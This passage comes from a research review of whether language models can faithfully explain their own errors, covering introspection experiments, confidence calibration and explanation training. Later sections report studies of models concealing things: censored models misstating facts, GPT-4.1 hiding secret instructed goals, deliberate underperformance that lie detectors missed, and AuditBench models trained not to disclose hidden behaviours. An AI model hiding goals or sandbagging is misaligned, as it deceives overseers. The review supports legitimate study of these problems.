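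Naming the concept depended mostly on different, later components, which supports Lederman and Mahowald. But the mechanism was more complicated than a general push towards "yes". For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers moved its activations from one concept towards the other and when they did the reverse. A single direction that promoted "yes" could have produced only one of those two reports.

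In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words and asked the model which word it was, with "none" as another option. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights identified the right word in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the words. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the concepts that each model located best. Llama 3.1 8B also named a word in 37% of the runs with no injection.

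In all three models, one small set of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it named. To separate these two effects, the researchers combined the first set's outputs from an injection at one word with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the word from the later heads' injection in about 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the first set's injection in 3% to 5%.

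However, finding the altered place may not require much insight into the computation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences and trained a simple linear classifier to find that sentence from the network's activations. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself did no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. On an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

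These figures come from a very conspicuous injection at the first layer, four times as large as the model's typical activations. When the injection was at layer 6, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a strong injection leaves an easily readable trace, so a model can report it without having wider access to its own computation.

Ferrara (2026) reports the least favourable result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara asked eight open models from seven families whether something had altered their computation, and none did better than chance, although the information was present inside them. Ferrara compared the models' answers with their answers under random disturbances of equal impact, and with the answers of an observer who saw only the text. These comparisons are stricter than those in most of the other studies. Zou and colleagues and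 Rubin and colleagues also chose the layers and intervention strengths at which their models did best, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

### What counts as introspection

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Lindsey writes that models still usually fail to introspect, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* reproduced the basic detection result in open models. Lindsey also expects a model to talk about a concept that has been injected, and regards the model's detection of it as the part that needs explaining.

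Researchers disagree about whether detecting a change in an internal state counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* says introspection requires a second-order representation, one that is about another internal state and not merely affected by it. It gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The paper doesn't count this as introspection, even though the rule would often be right. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

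Someone who wants to know why a model made an error can set aside most of this disagreement. They need a report that changes when the cause changes. A report from the imagined rule would be faithful whenever an alteration had triggered it, just as a fuel gauge is useful even though it doesn't represent itself as a gauge.

The gaslight result is a problem under any definition. A user who asks about an error needs to know whether the prompt or the network caused it, because the user can rewrite only the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B failed to make that distinction even though the sentence that caused the error was visible in the prompt.

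### From a planted concept to a false date

An injected concept is a large change that does not fit its context, and the model is usually told to look for it. The cause of an ordinary factual error typically has none of these features. If the assistant answered 1859 because that year is commonly linked to the Suez Canal, its activations would have been normal for a question about the canal. A mechanism that detects anomalies might therefore detect nothing. This is more likely given the earlier finding that some errors arise through much the same process as correct recall.

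Detecting that something went wrong would not be enough to explain an error, since the user has just told the model that much. An explanation has to identify which association, missing fact or misread word was responsible, and the models in these experiments did worst at this. A model that detected a real irregularity and then blamed its training data could be filling in the most available answer, as Qwen did with "apple". Some causes may also be impossible for a model to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* addresses which internal representations models can verbalise.

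None of these studies took a false answer that a model had given in normal use, established its cause, and asked the model to identify that cause. The closest is an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines. They gave models text that contradicted a fact the models had learned, such as text in which Rome is the capital of France. They used the activations to measure how strongly the network represented the learned answer and the contradicting one, and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. The models were shown some examples and then had to predict the level.

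This is similar to asking a model whether a document misled it, which users do. Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46% of the time for the learned answer and 54% for the contradicting one, while Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%. A classifier that received only the two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", did better in all four cases, with 48% to 57%, although it had no access to the conflict or to the later activations. The names may have been informative because models are less likely to give up facts about things that texts mention often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models were reporting on an internal conflict.

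A direct test would produce the same error in two different ways inside the model. In some runs, an experimenter could strengthen the association between the Suez Canal and the start of its construction until the model gave 1859 as the year the canal opened. In other runs, the experimenter could produce the same answer by raising the probability of "1859" just before the output. The visible conversation would be identical. If the model then blamed a confusion with the start of construction more often after the first intervention than after the second, its explanation would depend on the cause of the error, which a reader could not determine from the text. The experimenter would have to stop both interventions before asking for the explanation, or they might influence it directly.

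Lindsey ran a similarly structured experiment, but with an out-of-place word instead of a false statement. Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations at the original sentence, before the reply. The model then called the word an accident much less often. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the right pattern after the reply, did not have this effect.

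A model's claim that an error was a slip can therefore depend on what the network computed before the answer, so it is a better candidate for introspection than most reasons a model might give for an error. But Lindsey had inserted the word "bread" in both versions of the experiment, so the added pattern had not produced it either. When the model accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of it.

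## Whether models can tell that they did not know

Unlike a planted concept, which is artificial, a model's confidence in an answer arises in ordinary use, and anyone who knows the right answers can check it. "I was overconfident" should therefore be one of the easier explanations to test, but it can mean three things. The model may have stated too much confidence. The network may have given the answer too high a probability, whatever confidence the model stated. Or the network may have contained a sign that the model did not know the answer, but the sign had no effect on the answer it gave.

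The confidence a model states can differ from the probability it assigns to its answer. The assistant in the Suez example might have written "1859, I'm certain" after giving that date a probability of 40%, or it might have given the date a probability of 95% without expressing any confidence.

### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers:

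calibration error = 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

This model makes 16 errors at 60% confidence, as many as a calibrated model would make, so overconfidence explains none of them. At 95% confidence it makes 12 errors, where a calibrated model would make three. It is fair to call the model overconfident at that level, but we can't tell from these figures which nine errors are the extra ones.

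A model can also be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model states 72% confidence in every answer and gets 72 of 100 right, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for the 28 wrong answers as for the right ones.

### The confidence that models state

Recent models differ too much for a general verdict on whether they can tell when they don't know. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Each answer scored (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who picks one of four options at random and states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same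 as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. Five models scored worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models answered questions about a folder of invented financial documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 got 92 of 97 answers right when it stated at least 90% confidence, but only 13 of 20 when it stated 80% to 89%. A small drop in Fable 5's confidence was therefore a useful warning of error, while GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence gave almost no warning. Part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy may come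 from the grading program, which marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million".

Lee's age-matching study allows the same comparison within each of six models. A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence rose and fell exactly with correctness, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

| Model | Mean confidence, plain version | Accuracy, plain version | Correlation of confidence with correctness, four versions | Standard deviation of confidence, in points |
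|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | +0.119 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | −0.143 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | −0.015 | 12.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | −0.207 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | −0.273 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +0.015 | 5.2 |

Only Fable 5 was detectably more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and the difference was small. It was also underconfident, so "I was overconfident" would misdescribe its few errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its confidence was not detectably related to which answers were wrong. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

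The narrow ranges limit what the correlations can show. DeepSeek V4 stated about 88% nearly every time, and a near-constant number can't correlate strongly with anything. Its correlation of zero means the stated figure was uninformative, not that the model was calibrated. With only three texts, the negative correlations may also reflect a single text where confident mistakes happened to be common.

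### Confidence after the attempt

Users ask a model to explain an error after it has answered, so it matters whether models revise their confidence after an attempt. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared people with four chatbots on trivia, predictions of American football results and Academy Awards, and a drawing game similar to Pictionary. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that both groups overestimated their scores beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right. The researchers collected the data over two years, so some of the models are now old.

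Newer coding agents are also overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 software tasks, then gave the finished code to another agent running on the same model and asked how likely it was to work. GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents that could read the task and the existing code, but not the proposed solution, were slightly better at separating successes from failures, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution raises the model's estimate.

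Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the estimated chance of success by about 11 points for code that worked and 12 points for code that failed, so the model became better calibrated but no better at spotting failures. Similarly, a model that admits overconfidence after a user's complaint could just be expressing less confidence in general, as it would have done if the answer had been correct. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger on failed code, which would mean they got better at spotting failures, but the samples were too small to be sure.

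The gap was also wide in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, it put its chance of resolving a conjecture at 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them. Coding tasks and conjectures are not questions of fact, though, and a model may well be better at judging its memory for dates than its chances of solving an open problem.

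### The probability given to an answer

The view that models can mostly tell what they know goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. With extra training, they could predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, though these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

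The evidence for that view is stronger for models that have only been pretrained than for the assistants people use. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using the probabilities they assigned to the options in MMLU questions. That training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised the calibration error by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points to the error. For Qwen3 4B, the two changes together raised the error from 0.04 to 0.24.

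Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that reinforcement learning causes this overconfidence and supervised training does not. In supervised training, a model learns to predict example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for questions of some kind A is the right answer 70% of the time and B 30%, and that the model gives A a probability p. Supervised training minimises

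−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning with one point for a right answer maximises

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. Always answering A earns the most, so training pushes the model towards certainty in an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

The experiment supports only part of this. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further with each method on the same data. Supervised training cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. More reinforcement learning also lowered the error, to 0.135, when it should have raised it. They attribute this to a rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making confidence more informative. That is plausible, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the error fell by 2.8. Because Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, the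 experiment shows that supervised training can repair calibration but doesn't show what had damaged it.

Other results suggest that the contrast between the two methods is too simple. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), supervised fine-tuning often raised the probability of a model's answers while their quality fell. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) work with reinforcement learning that also rewards accurate confidence, and treat it as a promising way to improve calibration. The choice of what to reward probably matters more than the method. If a model loses (p − y)² points for stating probability p, its best policy in the example above is to state 70%. A reward for right answers only, as in benchmark scoring that favours guesses, gives it no incentive to do so.

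### Doubt before and after the answer

If a model works out its confidence only after it has answered, that confidence cannot have caused the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the point at which Gemma 3 27B forms the confidence it states about trivia answers. They copied the activations at the line break directly after one answer to the same position after another answer. The confidence stated for the second answer moved towards that of the first, although the visible question and answer had not changed. Intervening just before the answer had no such effect. The activations after the answer also accounted for differences in stated confidence that the answer's probability did not, so the stated confidence reflected more than that probability.

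On this evidence, a model that states high confidence is assessing an answer that already exists. That confidence could explain why the assistant added no warning to "1859" or did not correct itself in the next sentence, but not why it wrote the date.

A model's confidence before it answers may affect whether it answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and a warning that some might have no correct answer. This time GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. It abstained more often when it had given its original answer a lower probability, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%. So its doubt affected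 its behavior when the prompt let it abstain, but abstaining reduced the number of right answers by 53%, almost as much as the 63% reduction in wrong ones.

The same study strengthened or weakened a "confidence" direction in Gemma's activations, which moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the direction represents confidence, because the researchers found it by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which it barely preferred answering. Changing the direction's strength would therefore change the abstention rate even if the direction represented only the choice to answer and no estimate of being right.

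### Signs of ignorance inside the network

A claim that a model ignored its own doubt requires evidence that the doubt existed. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It confirmed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. A simple classifier that read the activations just after an answer was much better than stated confidence or output probabilities at predicting which wrong answers the model would reject. The researchers conclude that the model has more information about its own accuracy than it reports.

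That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the classifier predicted the model's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. When Gemma confirmed a wrong answer, its activations mostly predicted that it would. For those errors, about two thirds of the total, this signal showed no sign that the answer was wrong. A more relevant test used wrong answers that Gemma later changed. The activations predicted whether the new answer would be right with a score of 0.614, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the outward measures scored 0.475. This is weak evidence that Gemma had knowledge it did not report.

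Activations may also add little to what the output already shows. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built an error detector from everything visible at the output. Adding the activations raised its score on the same scale by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice ones. The gap between what a model computes and what it states is larger. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites classifiers that scored 0.6 to 0.8 from activations on questions where stated confidence was near chance, but the output probabilities also did better than stated confidence.

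Some errors seem to come with hardly any warning. *DECK* (2026) describes fabrications that a model repeats on every run with high probability, so neither inconsistency nor low confidence reveals them. A classifier on the final layer of Llama 3 8B also failed to detect them, and a middle layer contained only a weak signal. Unanswerable questions may be different, since the commit-abstain circuit contained useful information that the network lost before the output.

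### False answers that a model can recognise

The clearest case of unused knowledge comes from models trained to withhold it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied two Qwen3 models, which often deny or misstate facts about subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers compiled 90 questions that the models usually answered badly but sometimes answered well.

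They then showed each model its own responses, presented as another model's, and asked it to judge their accuracy. Both did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. Asking a model directly whether its last response contained any inaccurate statements worked less well. Qwen3-32B too often admitted to errors in truthful responses, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking admitted to errors more often after truthful responses than after false ones.

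Casademunt and colleagues have separate evidence that the models knew the facts. This matters because the models might have recognised the official tone of the false responses without knowing them. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the relevant facts before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects. The fine-tuning could not have supplied the facts, so they were already in the weights.

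"I did not know" would therefore be a false explanation of many of these errors, and "I was overconfident" would be hardly more accurate. A faithful explanation would mention the training that taught the model to answer this way. Most factual errors do not arise this way. The results are also good partly because the researchers left out responses that were hard to class as truthful or untruthful. Gemma confirmed 68% of its wrong trivia answers, which is a better guide to ordinary mistakes.

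The effect of presenting an answer as someone else's seems to be more general. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models identical answers, either in the model's own turn or in the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on the measure of confidence. When a user asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation, the answer is in the model's own turn, which is the less favourable condition for getting the model to doubt it.

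### What would make "overconfident" the right explanation

Overconfidence would be a faithful explanation of the Suez error if the assistant was more confident about such dates than its record justified, and if lowering that confidence made it abstain or add a warning. An experimenter could ask it for the opening dates of 200 canals, bridges and railways and compare its confidence with its accuracy, then offer it the option to abstain and see whether it abstained more often on the dates it had got wrong.

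If "too confident" just means "confident and wrong", then blaming an error on overconfidence only restates the error. A calibrated assistant that gives 90% to each of ten dates will get about one of them wrong. Overconfidence then fails the contrastive test, because the assistant's confidence in the other nine dates was no better justified.

Overconfidence is a misleading explanation if the assistant can recognise the mistake. A user can test this by opening a new conversation and presenting "1859" as a student's answer, mixed with correct dates for other canals. If the assistant reliably rejects 1859 and accepts the others, "I did not check the date against what I knew" would be closer to the truth. However, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues compare judging a finished answer to recognising a fact, which people can often do when they cannot recall it. The assistant may have had no warning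 before it wrote 1859, even if it could have rejected the date as soon as it was written.

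## Whether training can make self-explanations more faithful

Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it adds numbers, something its training had never taught it to describe. Developers could train models on correct descriptions if they had any. Researchers can't write these descriptions from a model's answers alone, but they can measure some causes of those answers by experiment and then train the model to report them.

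### Explanations with a measured answer

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interpretability methods to produce the correct answers. They chose a model to explain, called the target, and applied a method that answers some question about it. They then fine-tuned an explainer, which could be a copy of the target or a different model, to give the same answer. Training minimises

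loss = −average of ln p(correct explanation | question)

where p is the probability that the explainer assigns to the correct explanation. An explanation with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss before averaging, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11.

The researchers trained explainers on three tasks:

- **Describing features.** The explainer receives a direction from the target's activations, inserted into its input like a word, and describes the text that makes it active. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the correct description might be "city names".
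- **Predicting the effect of patched activations.** The target completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record the new output. The explainer receives the replacement and predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of removed input.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", then answers it again without the hint. The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.

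In the last two tasks, a correct reply states the measured effect of an intervention. A feature description is less informative about causes, because it covers what a feature responds to but not whether the feature influenced an answer.

The table shows the results for describing Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of scores gives a language model's rating of how well each description matched the reference. The other columns show how well another model could use the description to predict where a direction was active, measured as a correlation multiplied by 100.

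| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
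| Llama 3.1 8B without explanation training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The target model and its close variants gave better descriptions than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. On whole activations, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B did better than a trained Qwen3-8B, and training raised Llama's score by only about six points. The reference descriptions are imperfect. In a test of how well descriptions predicted activity on unseen features, the trained Llama's descriptions scored 45.1 and the reference descriptions scored 43.3.

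The other two tasks used Qwen3-8B as the target. After training, it predicted the exact result of patching 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0% for Qwen without the training. With the hints, the figures were 83.4%, 58.1% and 8.9%. Untrained Qwen predicted a changed answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers changed. Training therefore taught the model to report an influence that it had rarely reported before.

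### What the advantage of a copy shows

Li, Guo and colleagues take these results as evidence of privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* replies that the pattern follows from the architecture. The target model already computes in its own representational space, while another model must first learn how the target's activations correspond to its own. On this view, the advantage does not require a separate process for examining internal states, so it is not evidence of introspection.

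The table supports this reply. Aligning the 70B model's activations with the target's beforehand raised its score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, described it as well as the target described itself.

The reply fits the hint task less well, because both explainers read only text there. A copy of Qwen may instead have an advantage because it can simulate what it would answer without the hint, as Binder and colleagues suggested. An explanation reached this way could still be faithful, since comparing the answers with and without the hint shows whether the hint mattered.

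But the question about the hint already includes the suspected cause, and in the other two tasks an experimenter extracts the relevant activations and gives them to the explainer. A user who asks why the assistant answered 1859 provides neither a suspected cause nor activations, so the assistant would also have to find the cause.

### Explaining a model that training has changed

The researchers trained only the explainer, not the target model. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer that began as a copy of the target is no longer exactly the same model after training. If a developer released the explainer as an assistant, its claim that "without the hint I would have answered C" might be true of the original model but not of the assistant itself.

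Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which of the two such a model describes. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour, and added a penalty for changes in the behaviour itself:

loss = explanation loss + λ × change in behaviour

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One task used hints like those above. Another concerned moral judgements of Reddit posts, which can depend on whether the story is in the first or third person. The third concerned refusals, which can depend on the role a user claims to have.

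The penalty reduced the changes in behaviour but did not eliminate them. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks, even though all its training examples described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

The researchers also taught the model to answer nonsense questions full of invented words, without showing it explanations of those answers. It then predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions with 90.5% accuracy. This is good evidence that the explanations were not just memorised facts about the old model. The model may have succeeded because training led it to reuse the computation that produces its answers when explaining them. When the researchers copied activations between questions, the effects on answers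 and explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

A developer may therefore not need to remeasure every cause after each round of training. However, Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single type of cue, and they leave open whether broader explanation training would work as well.

### Training on the weights behind a choice

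Some causes are lasting preferences and not sentences in a prompt. *Self-Interpretability* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences and asked the models to state them. Each preference belonged to one of 100 imaginary decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, and its score was

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

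where a is the value of an attribute, on a common scale, and w is its weight, chosen at random between −100 and 100. The decision-maker always took the option with the higher score. A Macbeth with a weight of 80 on ceiling height and −40 on floor area would like small condos with high ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 choices that followed these rules, without showing them the weights. They then used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had almost no correlation with the new weights, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

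Next, the researchers trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with preferences that the researchers had not planted, raising the correlation for 100 new decision-makers from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This improvement is harder to interpret because these weights were not random. A model that became better at stating what people generally want in a condo would also have improved.

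*Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but points out that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about each preference, which the model later retrieves. The preference weights are also stable traits, whereas a factual error is a single event. If an assistant regularly gives the year construction began when asked when a canal opened, similar training might teach it to report that habit. To explain a particular wrong answer, such as 1859, it would still have to tell whether the habit caused it.

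### Accurate reports that bypass the cause

Training on correct explanations can also produce reports that are accurate but do not depend on what they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with very simple internal states. In one task, they trained Llama 3.2 1B to report how active a particular neuron had been at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely tracked the true values on new text.

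The researchers then replaced the neuron's activity with another value and asked again. For neurons in the later layers, the model's reports tracked the new values no better than chance, unless the word came right at the end of the text. The model had learned to estimate the activity from other signals that usually accompany it, much as someone might estimate the temperature from the month instead of a thermometer. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

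To correct it, they changed the neuron's activity during training as well, and rewarded the model for reporting the changed value:

loss = w × loss on natural values + (1 − w) × loss on changed values + β × change in behaviour

Here w balances the two kinds of example, and β limits how far the model's ordinary predictions drift. This training removed most of the bypass and made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The ability to report values extended to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers absent from training. Covering those required more training data.

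Explanations of factual errors could suffer from the same problem. Suppose a developer trained an assistant on hundreds of traced errors, and most of the wrong canal dates came from confusion with the date construction started. The assistant could learn to give that explanation for any wrong canal date. The explanation would usually be right, even for canals that weren't in the training examples, but the assistant would still give it if the date had come from a false document. To detect this, an experimenter would have to change the cause of the error while keeping the wrong date the same.

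Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, also trained models on altered activations. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained the model to identify that sentence. The smallest Llama model's accuracy, averaged over layers and injection strengths, rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%.

They then asked the model which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task it had not been trained on. Its best average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they describe as generalisation. Guessing would give 50%, so on average the trained model barely beat chance. At the most favourable layer and strengths, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the skill did transfer in some conditions.

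### Admitting a mistake

None of these experiments required a model to admit that it had been wrong. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to do so with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asked whether it had been true. The model learned to give both kinds of answer, and to reply "Yes, my previous response was true" or "No, my previous response was false."

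The researchers tested whether this training would make the model more honest about hidden goals. They gave it ordinary tasks with secret instructions. In one, it had to book flights for visitors but was told to book only American Airlines, even though it was more expensive. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal when asked. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, despite instructions to keep it confidential, and almost never confessed to a goal it did not have. Across four tasks, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details.

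This is a striking amount of transfer from 770 short examples, but the admissions don't explain why the model made the errors. "No, my previous response was false" would be a correct reply about the Suez date regardless of what caused the error. In the training data, the model gave false answers because the researchers were teaching it to, and no example asked it to give that reason. The secret goals were different because the model could read them in its instructions.

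The training also worked best for answers that the model could recognise as false. In a variation, the researchers used very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to call those answers false, most of the added honesty about hidden goals disappeared. When they trained it to call them true, which is how it apparently treated them, much of the honesty returned. So the method seems to teach a model to disclose information it already has. The ordinary factual errors that people ask about, however, are often statements that the model had treated as true.

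### From one kind of cause to another

If training teaches a model to report causes in general, its explanations should also improve for kinds of cause that were not in the training data. A lie-detection study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), shows how such generalization can fail. The researchers collected false statements that contradicted what a model had said under neutral questioning, along with other kinds of deceptive answer, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they themselves had lied.

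The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Training raised it from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model, so the models had apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of lie. Learning to recognise one false denial of ability helped with another, but detectors trained on other lies could hardly recognise deliberate underperformance.

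In one kind of lie, models chose a wrong option because of a planted cue, a star beside it, then justified the choice from the content of the question. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the justification may have no information about the star's influence. If so, training the model to call its explanation a lie would require it to report an influence it has no access to.

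In support, they note that models did better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The simplest question about the model itself allowed a one-letter reply, while the questions about another AI required a rationale and a score from 1 to 100. The labels were uncertain too, since a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

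Training on more varied examples has produced better transfer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small set of extra weights, an adapter, that made each copy describe its own habit.

The researchers tested the adapter on 56 models from a benchmark called AuditBench. The benchmark's developers had given these models other hidden behaviours and trained them not to disclose this. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 correctly described their hidden behaviour at least once. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next best tool.

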